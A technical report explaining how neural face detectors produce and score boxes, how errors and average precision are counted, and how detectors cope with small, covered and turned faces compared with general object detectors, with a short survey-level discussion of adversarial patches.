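# Face detectors under occlusion, perturbation and attack, compared with general object detectors

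## How a face detector works and how its errors are counted

A face detector takes a photograph or video frame and returns a list of rectangular boxes marking where it finds human faces, each with a score for how likely the box is to contain a face. If the image has no faces, the list should be empty. Most researchers now train and test face detectors on the dataset introduced in *WIDER FACE* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2015), which contains 32,203 images in which annotators drew boxes around 393,703 faces.

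A face detector marks the parts of an image that contain faces. Identifying a face, or deciding whether two photographs show the same person, is face recognition, which a different model then performs on the marked part of the image. Detection is the first step in face recognition, face tracking and reading expressions, according to the survey *Detect Faces Efficiently* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2021). If the detector misses a face, the later steps never process it.

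A person detector, unlike a face detector, draws a box around the whole body, even when the person has turned away from the camera and shows no face. The *WIDER Face and Pedestrian Challenge 2018* (2019) therefore held separate contests for faces and pedestrians. Persons are also one category among many for a general object detector, a model that finds and names objects of many kinds. The usual test for general detectors is the dataset from *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which selected 91 everyday categories but left 11 of them out of the first release. The remaining 80 include "person" but not "face".

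Researchers often hold that face detectors cope better than general ones with difficult images. In their review of related work in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) wrote that detecting faces is "typically less sensitive to the variation of face scales, angles" and outside influences such as occlusion (the covering of part of a face) and image quality. The sentence includes no measurement and does not specify what face detection is less sensitive than, although the lines after it contrast face detection with general object detection. The paper itself is about a small computed image that makes detectors miss a face when pasted on it. To judge the claim, and what it implies about attacks, a reader needs to know how a detector produces its boxes and what counts as an error.

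### From pixels to boxes

Early detectors used hand-designed features. The best known, the Viola–Jones detector of 2001, looked for simple light-and-dark patterns like those that eyes and mouths produce, and rejected most of the image in a chain of quick tests. Today's detectors are neural networks that learn their features from labelled photographs. The review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) lists cascades of small networks, single networks that score a dense set of preset boxes, and compact designs, some of which don't use preset boxes. Most modern face detectors use preset boxes, according to Feng and colleagues. *RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives the sizes and counts for each stage of such a detector, so it is a convenient example to follow.

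Suppose the image is 640 by 640 pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over it and records their responses in grids called feature maps. Each cell of a feature map holds a few hundred numbers (256 in RetinaFace) that summarise the area of the image around it. RetinaFace uses five maps at different resolutions. The finest has 160 by 160 cells, one for every 4 pixels in each direction, and the coarsest has 10 by 10, one for every 64 pixels. Coarse maps carry more information about what a region contains, so the network passes this information down to the finer maps, which preserve the detail needed to locate the contents precisely.

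RetinaFace then places three square anchors on every cell. An anchor is a preset box used as a first guess at where a face might be. The anchors measure about 16, 20 and 25 pixels a side on the finest map and 256, 323 and 406 on the coarsest, and each size is roughly 1.26 times the next smaller one. The five maps have 34,100 cells in total, so there are 102,300 anchors, three quarters of them on the finest map.

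For each anchor, the network computes a confidence score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the anchor contains a face. It also computes four corrections, which shift the anchor horizontally and vertically and change its width and height. These corrections stretch a square anchor to fit faces, which in photographs range from square to about one and a half times as long as they are wide. RetinaFace also predicts the positions of five landmarks: the two eye centres, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

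The detector produces 102,300 scored boxes for an image that may hold two faces. It reports only the boxes that score above a threshold, which removes most of them. The threshold depends on the purpose. Yang, Wei and colleagues set it at 0.99 because they wanted almost every reported face to be real. Researchers who want to measure a detector over its whole range keep boxes with much lower scores.

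Several neighbouring anchors usually respond to the same face, so duplicate boxes remain after thresholding. To remove them, the detector measures how much two boxes overlap, and the standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000. Their IoU is 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

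Non-maximum suppression is the usual way to remove duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with that one exceeds a limit, and repeats with the best box left. With a limit of 0.5, it deletes the second box in the example. That is correct if both boxes belong to one face, but not if they belong to two people, one standing almost directly behind the other. A partly hidden face in a crowd can therefore be deleted at this last step even though the network gave it a good score. In their tests, Deng and colleagues used a variant that merges boxes with an IoU above 0.4.

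IoU is also used to label anchors for training. RetinaFace labels an anchor as a face if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.5 and as background if it is below 0.3, and it leaves out the anchors in between. More than 99% of anchors end up as background, and most of those are easy to classify, such as blank wall or sky. Together they would outweigh the few anchors that hold faces, so Deng and colleagues trained only on the background anchors that the network got most wrong, about three for every anchor on a face.

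This sequence has stayed the same through many changes to the network. In *Weave Mamba Fusion*, Kim and Jung (2026) redesigned how a detector combines its feature maps and built a model with 0.34 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as a mid-sized RetinaFace. Their detector still computes a score, a box and five landmarks for each anchor, and ends with non-maximum suppression.

### Counting errors

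A face detector can miss a real face or report a face where there is none. Counting these errors requires a rule for when a reported box matches a face. On WIDER FACE, the reported box must have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box. A reported box that matches no annotated face is a false positive, and so is a second box on a face that another box has already matched.

Recall is the share of real faces that the detector finds. Precision is the share of reported faces that are real. Imagine a photograph with three people in it, Anna, Ben and Carla. Carla has a scarf up to her eyes. The detector reports four boxes:

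| Rank | Score | What the box covers | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Anna's face | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.90 | a wall clock | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Ben's face | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.40 | a clenched hand | 2/4 | 2/3 |

With all four boxes, precision is 0.50 and recall 0.67, and Carla's is the missed face. A threshold of 0.70 drops the hand and raises precision to 0.67 at no cost. A threshold of 0.95 leaves only Anna: precision is perfect and recall falls to 0.33. On real data the exchange can be severe. At their threshold of 0.99, Yang, Wei and colleagues' detector had a precision of 99.4% on the whole WIDER FACE validation set, with no disturbance of any kind, and found 22.5% of the faces. On the subset that the dataset's makers graded as easy it found 73.4%. (The grades came from a general-purpose method for proposing object locations: the harder it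 found the faces, the harder the grade.)

Average precision (AP) summarises precision over all levels of recall, so it does not depend on a single threshold. In the example, the detector reaches the first third of recall at a precision of 1 and the second third at a precision of 2/3. It never reaches the last third, which counts as 0. AP is the mean of these three values, 5/9, or about 0.56.

AP depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all four scores would leave AP at 0.56, but a camera with its threshold at 0.70 would no longer report any faces. This is why Yang, Wei and colleagues reject AP as a measure of whether an attack has worked.

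AP also depends on how strictly the boxes must match. Under the 0.5 rule, a box of the right size around a 100-pixel face may sit up to 33 pixels to one side and still count. For a face 12 pixels wide, the limit is 4 pixels. The organisers of the 2018 challenge averaged AP over ten IoU limits, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. At 0.95, the 100-pixel box may be off by less than 3 pixels, and the box with an IoU of 0.67 would count as a hit at four of the ten limits. RetinaFace, trained with landmarks, reached an AP of 91.7% on the hard validation faces under the 0.5 rule, and 52.3% under the average of ten. Tests on COCO normally use that average, which is one reason why AP figures from WIDER FACE and COCO are not directly comparable.

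### What a general object detector does differently

Face detection borrowed much of this method from general object detection, and the main steps are the same. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, a general detector that also uses a set of feature maps, about 100,000 anchors, a score threshold (here 0.05) and non-maximum suppression with a limit of 0.5.

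RetinaFace classifies each anchor as face or not face. RetinaNet gives each anchor a separate score for every category, which on COCO means 80 scores per anchor and about eight million per image. Objects also vary more in shape than faces do, so RetinaNet gives each cell nine anchors in three proportions, including one twice as wide as it is high and one twice as high as it is wide. Researchers compute AP for each category and average the results, so a COCO score combines easy and hard categories.

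A general detector can also find an object and give it the wrong label, which a face detector cannot do. That may be enough for an attacker who wants a stop sign to be detected as something else. An attacker targeting a face detector can only aim for a missed face or a false detection.

### Who chose the disturbance?

Many things can disturb an image before it reaches a detector. This report distinguishes them by who chose the disturbance and what that person knew about the model.

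Occlusion occurs when something such as a mask, a hand, a hat or another person's shoulder covers part of the face, usually without any intent to fool the detector. The WIDER FACE annotators labeled a face partially occluded if 1% to 30% of its area was hidden and heavily occluded if more was. They drew the box around their estimate of the whole face, including the hidden part. A surgical mask covers roughly the lower half of the face, so it counts as heavy occlusion.

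A natural corruption lowers the quality of an image without covering anything in particular. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard computer-generated set, which has 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) applied similar tests to six face detectors, comparing each detector's output on a clean image with its output on a corrupted copy. This measures stability, so a detector is not penalized for missing the same face in both images.

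An adversarial perturbation is a small change to many or all pixels, computed to make a model fail. It may be too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial patch is a plainly visible image of limited area, computed for the same purpose. Yang, Wei and colleagues scaled a square patch to half the side of the face box, or a quarter of the box's area. By area alone, it would count as a partial occlusion on the WIDER FACE scale. A bandage of the same size would hide as much of the face, but its pattern would not be tuned against the detector's scores.

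Hendrycks and Dietterich define the distinction mathematically for classifiers, models that assign one label to a whole image. Let f be the model, x an image and y the right answer. Corruption robustness is the average probability that f(c(x)) = y over corruptions c, weighted by how often each occurs. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y for any change δ smaller than some budget b. A model can do well on the average and very badly at the minimum, because a change that defeats it may almost never arise by chance. For a detector, recall or precision replaces the probability of a right answer, and the gap between average and worst case remains.

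How close an attacker gets to that minimum depends on what they know about the detector. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. With a copy of the model, the attacker can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would lower a face's score, change all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. To make a patch, the attacker changes only the pixels inside the square and uses many photographs at once so that a single patch works on all of them. A detector is harder to attack this way than a classifier, because the attacker must lower the score of every anchor that could report the face. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it images and see its output.

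Some people try to defeat a model without calculating anything. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages in which the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images. Similarly, someone may pull up a scarf to avoid a camera, but the scarf's pattern was not designed using the model, so for the detector it is ordinary occlusion.

An attacker without access to the target can also compute an attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works on the target. Yang, Wei and colleagues tested this with patches computed on three other face detectors. Their target found 73.4% of the easy faces with no patch and 2.7% with a patch computed on the target itself. It found 3.8% with a patch computed on a detector of the Faster R-CNN type, but that detector used the target's own design as its first stage. It found 29.9% and 28.7% with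 patches from two less closely related detectors, and covering the face with anything would cause part of the drop from 73.4%. All of these detectors were trained on the same photographs, so even the weaker results are for an attacker who knew more about the target than an outsider would.

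## Why face detectors tolerate changes of size, angle and covering

One explanation for this tolerance is that faces are alike. Chairs and dogs come in many outlines, but nearly every face has two eyes above a nose and a mouth below it. A detector that has learned this layout could find a masked face from the eyes and brows alone. Deng and colleagues report that face boxes vary less in proportion than boxes around general objects but much more in size, from several pixels to about a thousand.

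Training a general object detector only on faces, a single category with a fixed layout, is not enough to make it do well on hard faces. In *Face Attention Network*, Wang, Yuan and Yu (2017) trained RetinaNet on WIDER FACE with the settings its designers had chosen for the 80 categories of COCO. It reached an AP of 92.6% on the easy validation faces and 91.2% on the medium ones, but only 63.4% on the hard ones. The hard subset also contains the easy and medium faces, so the detector must have done even worse on the difficult faces alone.

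Wang and colleagues then changed the detector in steps until it reached 88.8% on the hard faces:

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet's own anchors | 92.6 | 91.2 | 63.4 |
| Anchors from 8 to 645 pixels instead | 91.8 | 90.5 | 69.8 |
| Anchors from 16 to 406 pixels instead | 89.0 | 87.7 | 79.8 |
| The same, with attention | 88.4 | 88.4 | 80.9 |
| The same, with random cropping in training | 94.0 | 93.0 | 86.8 |
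| The same, tested at several image sizes | 95.3 | 94.2 | 88.8 |

The dataset is the same in every row, so the gain of 25.4 points comes from how Wang and colleagues built, trained and tested the detector. New anchors account for 16.4 points, random cropping for 5.9, testing at several sizes for 2.0 and attention for 1.1. These shares depend somewhat on the order in which the changes are added. For example, testing at several sizes added 3.3 points without the cropping. Wang and colleagues trained the models with cropping for 130 rounds and the others for 30, so longer training may explain part of the 5.9 points.

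The attention mechanism was designed for covered faces. A side branch of the network learns to predict a map of where the faces are, and the detector multiplies each feature by the exponential of the map's value. This gives the face more weight while keeping information about its surroundings. On MAFA, a dataset of 35,806 masked faces from the internet, attention raised AP on the covered faces from 75.5% to 76.5%.

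### Anchors that fit small faces

RetinaNet's smallest anchor is 32 pixels a side. A 16-pixel face fills at most a quarter of that anchor's area, so their IoU is at most 0.25. Wang and colleagues' training rule labels any anchor with an IoU below 0.4 as background, so the network learns to score such a face as background. Anchors of 16 pixels prevent this.

Small anchors also have to be close together. *Seeing Small Faces from Robust Anchor's Perspective* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) explains why. When a face and an anchor are the same size, their IoU depends on the distance between their centres as a fraction of that size. A same-sized anchor that is 8 pixels too far right and 8 pixels too low has an IoU of 0.62 with a 64-pixel face, but only 0.14 with a 16-pixel face. The paper's baseline detector found almost all faces larger than 64 pixels and far fewer of those under 16. Halving the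 distance between anchors helped, as did adding small anchors between the existing ones.

The detector that Yang, Wei and colleagues attacked makes the effect easy to count. It places anchors of 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels every 4 pixels and trains an anchor as a face if their IoU is above 0.6. Take a square face with sides of s pixels, centred on an anchor of the same size. Another anchor of that size, shifted by a pixels sideways and b pixels up or down, shares an area of (s − a)(s − b) with the face. Together they cover 2s² − (s − a)(s − b). The IoU is above 0.6 exactly when

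(s − a)(s − b) > 0.75 s².

An anchor matches a 64-pixel face if the two share more than 3,072 square pixels. An anchor shifted 12 pixels sideways shares 52 × 64 = 3,328 and matches. One shifted 16 pixels shares 48 × 64 = 3,072, which gives an IoU of exactly 0.6, and just fails. In the row level with the centre of the face, 7 anchors match. Another 7 match in each of the rows 4 pixels above and below, 5 in each of the rows 8 pixels away and 3 in each of the rows 12 pixels away, for a total of 7 + 14 + 10 + 6 = 37.

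To match a 16-pixel face, an anchor must overlap it by more than 192 square pixels. The nearest neighbouring anchor, 4 pixels away, overlaps it by exactly 12 × 16 = 192, so only the centred anchor matches. The same calculation gives 9 matching anchors for a 32-pixel face and 141 for a 128-pixel face.

This suggests that a larger face has more anchors than it needs to be detected. Training pushes all 37 anchors towards a high score, but one high score is enough, so the detector may still find the face when a disturbance lowers only some of the scores. A 16-pixel face has few or no spare anchors, which fits the drop in recall that Zhu, Tao and colleagues measured.

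But the 37 scores are far from independent. The anchors' centres all lie within 12 pixels of the face's centre in either direction, and the same filters compute every score from largely the same pixels, so a hand over the eyes affects all of them. The count comes from the matching rule in training and does not measure how many scores stay above the threshold when something covers half the face. Yang, Wei and colleagues' patch pushed all the scores below the threshold on most faces.

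Real faces also rarely have an anchor's exact position or size. A 16-pixel face matches four anchors if its centre lies midway between them. A 45-pixel face matches none, because its IoU is at most 0.51 with a 32-pixel anchor and 0.49 with a 64-pixel one. *Group Sampling for Scale Invariant Face Detection* (Ming, Wei and colleagues, 2019), which introduced this detector, therefore adds a second pass that matches leftover faces to an anchor with an IoU of at least 0.4.

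They also found that the unequal counts distort training. At first, 16-pixel anchors on faces made up 2.1% of the training examples and 128-pixel anchors on faces 6.9%. When they instead drew the same number of examples from each anchor size, the AP of the 16-pixel anchors alone rose from 65.6% to 74.1%, and that of the whole detector from 80.2% to 82.8%.

In the same experiments, the mix of training examples at each size made more difference than the number of feature maps. The detector's AP was 82.1% with anchors spread over four maps and 81.6% with the same anchors all on the finest map. These results cast doubt on the common explanation that a detector handles many sizes because it uses feature maps at several resolutions. In a later journal version, Ming and colleagues extended the finding from faces to objects in general.

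Adding anchors can make detection worse. According to *HAMBox* (2019), larger anchors match each face more often but leave more faces with no match at all. The detector in *S3FD* (2017) uses 34,125 anchors on a 640 by 640 image. About three quarters of these are 16 pixels wide, and they cause most of its false detections. To reduce these errors, the detector computes several background scores for each of the smallest anchors and uses the highest. When Wang and colleagues widened the range of anchor sizes to between 8 and 645 pixels, AP on the hard faces fell by 10 points. They attribute the drop to the extra background boxes.

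Recent detectors work with fewer anchors. Kim and Jung's 2026 detector has 16,800, about a sixth as many as RetinaFace. When built on ResNet-152, the large network that RetinaFace also uses, it reached 91.2% on the hard faces, half a point below RetinaFace. However, both teams tested each photograph at several sizes, which multiplies the number of boxes.

### Small, covered and turned faces in training

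Small anchors need small faces to train on, which WIDER FACE provides. Half of its faces are 10 to 50 pixels high, compared with 8% in FDDB and 12% in AFW, two older test sets. Before WIDER FACE, researchers often trained on AFLW, a facial landmark dataset that leaves out many small, blurred and heavily covered faces. Yang, Luo and colleagues tested four detectors trained on other data, and none reached an AP above 12% on WIDER FACE's small faces.

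Training at many scales widens the range further. Yang, Wei and colleagues resized each training image by a random factor between 0.25 and 2, so a 64-pixel face appears at sizes from 16 to 128 pixels. *PyramidBox* (2018) introduced a more targeted method, which picks a face at random, say one of 140 pixels, and finds the nearest anchor size, 128. It then picks a smaller anchor size at random, say 32, shrinks the whole image by a factor of 32/140, and crops a 640-by-640-pixel area containing the face. This turns large faces into extra training examples of small ones.

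The object sizes a network trained on before faces also affect how well it detects faces of different sizes. Most detectors start from a network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Hu and Ramanan (2016) found in *Finding Tiny Faces* that the average object is between 40 and 140 pixels in size in more than 80% of ImageNet's categories. For faces 25 pixels high, a detector tuned to that size scored 69%, while one tuned to 50 pixels scored 75% when the image was doubled in size. The second detector scored higher even though the training set has fewer faces of 50 pixels than of 25. For faces 250 pixels high, halving the size of the image raised the score from 89% to 94%.

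So part of what looks like tolerance of size comes from resizing the image until the face has a size that the network handles well. Wang and colleagues measured how much depends on this. They ran their finished detector on the same photographs, scaled so that the shorter side had a given length:

| Shorter side (pixels) | AP on hard faces | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54.6% | 24 ms |
| 600 | 73.5% | 36 ms |
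| 800 | 83.4% | 52 ms |
| 1,000 | 86.8% | 68 ms |
| 1,200 | 87.6% | 93 ms |

The network's weights are the same in each row. A system that shrinks its video to save time will therefore miss small faces that count toward the published score.

Covered faces are harder to collect. Wang and colleagues counted about 26% of the faces in WIDER FACE as occluded, and about 16% as heavily occluded. They judged this too few and used random cropping to produce more. Each crop is a square with a side between 0.3 and 1 times the photograph's shorter side. If the edge of the square cuts through a face whose centre is inside, the visible part stays in the training set as a face. At least a quarter of the face remains, unless the face is more than twice as wide or high as the square. The network therefore learns to detect half a face or a face without a chin.

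When a face is cropped, nothing lies over the missing part, and the box shrinks to what remains, whereas a covered face's box in WIDER FACE includes the hidden part. Cropping and then enlarging the image also makes small faces bigger, as Wang and colleagues point out, so their 5.9 points don't measure the effect of occlusion alone.

*Depth-Copy-Paste* (Guo, 2025) compared ways of producing harder training images. Without any of them, the detector scored 76.9% on the hard faces. Blanking out random patches of the image (Cutout), the closest of these methods to covering a face, raised the score by 1.4 points to 78.3%. Pasting people into other photographs at random instead raised it to 79.1%. Guo's own method cuts out only the visible parts of a person, chooses a suitable background and uses depth estimates to find a plausible place for them. It raised the score to 80.3%. At the best mixture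 of real and composed images, it also improved all seven face detectors tested by 1.6 to 3.9 points. The baseline scores are well below the published results of the same detectors, so some of the gain may disappear with better training. Because the pasted people are unobstructed, the method mainly adds variety of scene.

The training method in *Robust Face Detection via Learning Small Faces on Hard Images* (2020) also improves detection of hard faces without a more complex network. It concentrates on whole images that are difficult for the detector.

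There is less evidence that face detectors tolerate changes of angle than changes of size or covering. Wang and colleagues added anchors one and a half times as long as they are wide because faces in profile have roughly that shape. But in training, they, Deng and colleagues, and Yang, Wei and colleagues only mirrored, cropped, resized or recoloured the photographs, and did not rotate them. These detectors must therefore learn to handle tilted heads mostly from the tilted heads already in those photographs.

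### The surroundings of a face, and the parts inside it

A face 10 pixels high has no visible eyes or mouth corners, so the fixed layout of facial features is of little use in detecting it. Deng and colleagues graded about 199,000 faces in WIDER FACE by how easily a person could mark landmarks on them. For 94,095 of these, nearly half, an annotator could recognize the face only from its context, such as a neck, shoulders or a row of other people.

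To measure how much context helps a detector, Hu and Ramanan compared a network that saw only the face with one that also saw its surroundings. The wider view improved accuracy by 18.9% for faces 25 pixels high and by 1.5% for faces 250 pixels high. Views wider than about 300 pixels worsened results for small faces because the network began to memorise its training images. People showed the same pattern when asked to sort real faces from the detector's mistakes, and a surrounding window of 300 pixels cut their errors on small faces by 20%.

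Kim and Jung extend the argument to covered faces, which also offer little information themselves. Their detector combines a fine and a coarse feature map so that each position can draw on distant parts of the image. This raised AP on the hard faces to 87.1%, from 84.8% with a standard method of combining the maps. The hard subset includes both small and covered faces, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the covered ones. The benefit is not limited to faces, since adding the same component to EfficientDet, a general object detector, raised its AP on COCO from 34.5% to 36.2%.

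Training on landmarks is the most direct way to teach a detector the layout of a face. Deng and colleagues marked five landmarks on each of 84,600 training faces for RetinaFace. This raised AP on the hard faces from 91.3% to 91.7%, which they call a significant improvement. AP averaged over ten IoU thresholds, a stricter measure, rose by 0.8 points, so landmarks also help to place the box more exactly. These gains are much smaller than the 16.4 points that Wang and colleagues gained from new anchors, but Deng and colleagues started with a much stronger detector, which had less room to improve. Landmark training also doesn't help with faces too small to mark.

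### Does the tolerance belong to faces?

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue in *TinaFace* that there is "no gap between face detection and generic object detection". They point out that objects of all kinds also appear small, turned, covered, blurred and badly lit, and that even make-up and facial expressions have counterparts in other objects' changes of colour and shape. If they are right, face detection is general object detection with one category, and special methods for faces are unnecessary.

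To show this, they built a face detector from RetinaNet and existing parts designed for general detection or image classification. These include filters that can adjust where they sample the image, and a branch that predicts each box's IoU and lowers the score of badly placed boxes. The detector uses no landmarks and scored 92.1% on the hard test faces, or 92.4% when they combined its results on enlarged, shrunken, shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph. RetinaFace scored 91.4% on that test with a much larger network.

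The borrowed parts contributed little, raising the starting version's score on the hard validation faces from 92.4% to 93.0%. Wang and colleagues' unmodified RetinaNet, also built on ResNet-50, had scored 63.4% on the same faces. Most of the 29-point difference between the starting version and RetinaNet must come from the settings. Zhu, Cai and colleagues used anchors as small as 10 pixels, a finer feature map, a minimum IoU of 0.35 for a match, random crops and 630 rounds of training.

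These results support their claim about methods, since nothing in the detector's design is specific to faces. But they chose anchor sizes that cover tiny faces, and matched the anchors' proportions to the average face in WIDER FACE. One anchor shape can work for every face because faces are so uniform, but it would work badly for a detector that must find both giraffes and buses. The fixed outline of the face therefore helps, mainly by making the detector simpler to set up.

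A direct test would train the same network once on faces and once on another single category, such as cats or bottles, with equal numbers of examples at equal sizes, then compare how well the two versions detect covered and rotated objects. None of the experiments above does this. The indirect evidence suggests that face detectors' tolerance comes from data and training rather than anything special about faces. RetinaNet trained on faces alone did poorly until Wang and colleagues changed its settings. Two of the remedies, balanced examples and better use of context, also improve general detectors or carry over to them. On this view, a face detector trained on WIDER FACE is less sensitive than a general detector trained on COCO largely because its designers fitted it to small and covered examples of one category.

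Researchers still design detector components specifically for faces. *Towards Robust Classroom Attendance* (2026) reviews detectors including SFE-DETR, which was built to find small faces in cluttered and partly covered scenes, and YOLO-FaceV2, which has components for handling changes of scale and occlusion.

If the tolerance came from the training data, it should fail on faces unlike those in the data, and it does. Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this while preparing *RoboCap-10k*, 10,000 hours of video from cameras on workers' hats. They had to blur every face, so they compared RetinaFace with a detector they had trained on about 1,000 hours of such video. The video often shows faces from above, near the edge of a wide-angle lens, behind tools and hands, or blurred by the wearer's movement.

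With each detector set to produce one false detection per five frames, RetinaFace found 29.8% of the 1,336 test faces and the new detector found 87.7%. A box counted as correct at an IoU of 0.3, which is more lenient than the WIDER FACE rule. On faces of 24 to 32 pixels, RetinaFace found 6.5% and the new detector found 69.8%. These faces are larger than RetinaFace's smallest anchors, so a lack of small anchors cannot explain the difference. On one pair of the six cameras, RetinaFace found 2.5% of the faces and the new detector found 88.8%.

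Hughes and colleagues tested on the same kind of camera that had supplied their training video, which favours their detector. Their comparison does not show whether it would do well on ordinary photographs, or how much each difficulty contributed. But the test faces had the same layout of eyes, nose and mouth as those in WIDER FACE, and learning that layout did not help RetinaFace much. *InfantFace* (2026), a detector for newborns in hospital, likewise did not rely on standard face datasets alone. It was trained in one stage on CelebA, FDDB and WIDER FACE, and adapted with a separate set of images of newborns.

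## What tests show about size, angle and occlusion

If face detectors are less sensitive than general ones, their scores should fall less when their target gets smaller, turns or is hidden behind something else. Researchers have measured these drops for both kinds of detector, but nearly always in separate studies, with different images and different rules for counting a detection as correct. The rules affect the scores so much that this section explains them before giving the results.

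### Why the benchmark scores do not compare

WIDER FACE counts a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, while COCO averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. *InfantFace* reports both measures for the same face detectors. Three of them were ready-made: MTCNN, a chain of three small networks; SCRFD, a fast single network; and DSFD, a larger detector designed for small and covered faces. Each cell gives the AP at 0.5, then the average over the ten thresholds, both in percent.

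| Test images | MTCNN | SCRFD | DSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | 98 / 82 | 99 / 89 | 99 / 90 |
| WIDER FACE | 98 / 62 | 100 / 76 | 99 / 76 |
| FDDB | 99 / 39 | 100 / 51 | 100 / 48 |
| CelebA | 77 / 17 | 87 / 23 | 82 / 20 |
| Hospital video of newborns | 54 / 22 | 81 / 36 | 85 / 40 |

On FDDB, DSFD scores 100% by one rule and 48% by the other, with the same boxes on the same photographs.

The table is useful for comparing the two numbers in a cell, but not for judging how good these detectors are. To get public images with a single face, the researchers ran all three detectors and kept only the images on which all three found a face in nearly the same place. This left 4,765 of the roughly 16,100 public images in WIDER FACE, so the scores near 100% come from photographs on which the detectors had already succeeded. For VGGFace2, the researchers also used the average of the three detectors'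 boxes as the right answer, which explains the high scores under both rules. They did not filter the hospital video this way.

The stricter average also depends on how each dataset's annotators drew their boxes. When the researchers trained their own detector further on CelebA, it scored 88% on CelebA and 20% on WIDER FACE by this average. After further training on FDDB instead, it scored 89% on FDDB and 40% on WIDER FACE. FDDB's annotators had drawn ellipses, which the researchers converted to rectangles. A detector trained on one dataset's boxes will therefore score lower on a dataset whose boxes are drawn differently, even when it finds every face.

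People also disagree on the edges of a face. For *Evaluation of Human and Machine Face Detection*, Gurkan and Suchow (2021) collected 1,000 photographs of people with uncommon appearances, for example because of body modifications, genetic disorders or cultural dress, and had ten people draw a box around the face in each. On average, a person's box had an IoU of 0.82 with the median box. A box that close passes seven of COCO's ten limits and fails at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Ordinary faces may be easier to box, but humans probably couldn't get a perfect strict score either.

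In *RefineFace*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2019) adapted RetinaNet to faces, and its AP fell quickly as the IoU limit rose. On the hard validation faces, it was 88.0% at an IoU of 0.5, 76.4% at 0.6, 57.8% at 0.7 and 28.5% at 0.8. Letting the network correct its larger anchors twice instead of once added 0.8 points at 0.5 and 9.7 points at 0.8, so a change that barely affects the score under the WIDER FACE rule can matter a great deal under COCO's.

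One detector scoring 90% on WIDER FACE and another scoring 50% on COCO is therefore weak evidence about which is better. A fairer comparison is the share of its score on easy cases that each detector keeps on difficult ones. This share still depends on the matching rule, but it removes the difference in overall score level.

### Size

Yang, Luo and colleagues tested four detectors available in 2015 on WIDER FACE, grouping the faces by height into small (10 to 50 pixels), medium (50 to 300) and large (over 300). The detectors were Viola–Jones; ACF, a method first developed for pedestrians; DPM, which models a face as a set of connected parts; and Faceness, a neural network that scores facial parts. On uncovered faces, the best detectors reached an average precision above 80% for large faces and about 70% for medium ones, but none exceeded 12% for small ones.

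Small size was a problem for general methods too. Yang, Luo and colleagues also ran EdgeBox, which proposes places where an object of any kind might be. With 8,000 proposals per image, it located more than 90% of the medium and large faces, but even with 10,000 it located fewer than 30% of the small ones.

In 2015, the four older detectors scored up to 75% on the easy subset of WIDER FACE and below 30% on the hard one. Zhang, Chi and colleagues report that scores on the hard subset rose from 40% to 90% within three years. Their own detector reached 97.2% on the easy validation faces, 96.2% on the medium ones and 92.0% on the hard ones, so its hard score was about 95% of its easy score.

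A detector with an AP near 90% can still make many errors. When the adapted RetinaNet's threshold was low enough to find 90% of the hard faces, about half of its reported boxes were false, and it could not find about 5% of the faces at any threshold. An improved version produced 13,163 false boxes on the validation photographs at 90% recall and almost eight times as many, 103,586, at 95%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues plotted the scores of correct and false boxes by size and found that the two groups overlap more as the boxes get smaller.

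For general detectors, COCO classes objects by area as small (up to 32 × 32 pixels), medium (up to 96 × 96) or large. Newer datasets such as *PMMA* (2026), a collection of images of mobility aids, use the same bands. WIDER FACE uses different ones, so a face of 40 × 40 pixels is small there but would be medium in COCO. In 2017 tests by Lin and colleagues, RetinaNet scored 50.2% on large objects, 42.7% on medium ones and 21.8% on small ones, so its score on small objects was 43% of its score on large ones.

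Comparing 95% with 43% overstates the face detector's advantage. The hard subset of WIDER FACE includes all the easy faces, which raise the average, whereas COCO's small band contains only small objects. COCO's strict IoU thresholds penalize small objects more, because the same shift in pixels reduces a small box's IoU further. The face detector had also been trained on a dataset in which half the faces are small.

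More recent work on general detectors confirms that object size matters and shows that the choice of dataset can hide its effect. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a user describes in words. It reduced the detail in each image and measured what share of its AP each detector kept. Detectors kept more on large objects than on small ones, and almost all kept a high share when an image contained a single object. On ODinW-13, a group of 13 datasets in which only about 10% of objects are small, the detectors kept about 60% of their AP. This was nearly twice the share they kept on COCO, where about 42% of objects are small. Pathak and colleagues warn that datasets like ODinW-13 give a false impression of robustness.

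The same warning applies to older face datasets. FDDB has few small faces, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues' detector found 99.1% of its faces with 1,000 false boxes across the dataset. The detector scored 99.45% on the older PASCAL Face dataset. These results leave almost no room for improvement and don't show much about how well it finds faces in the back row of a crowd.

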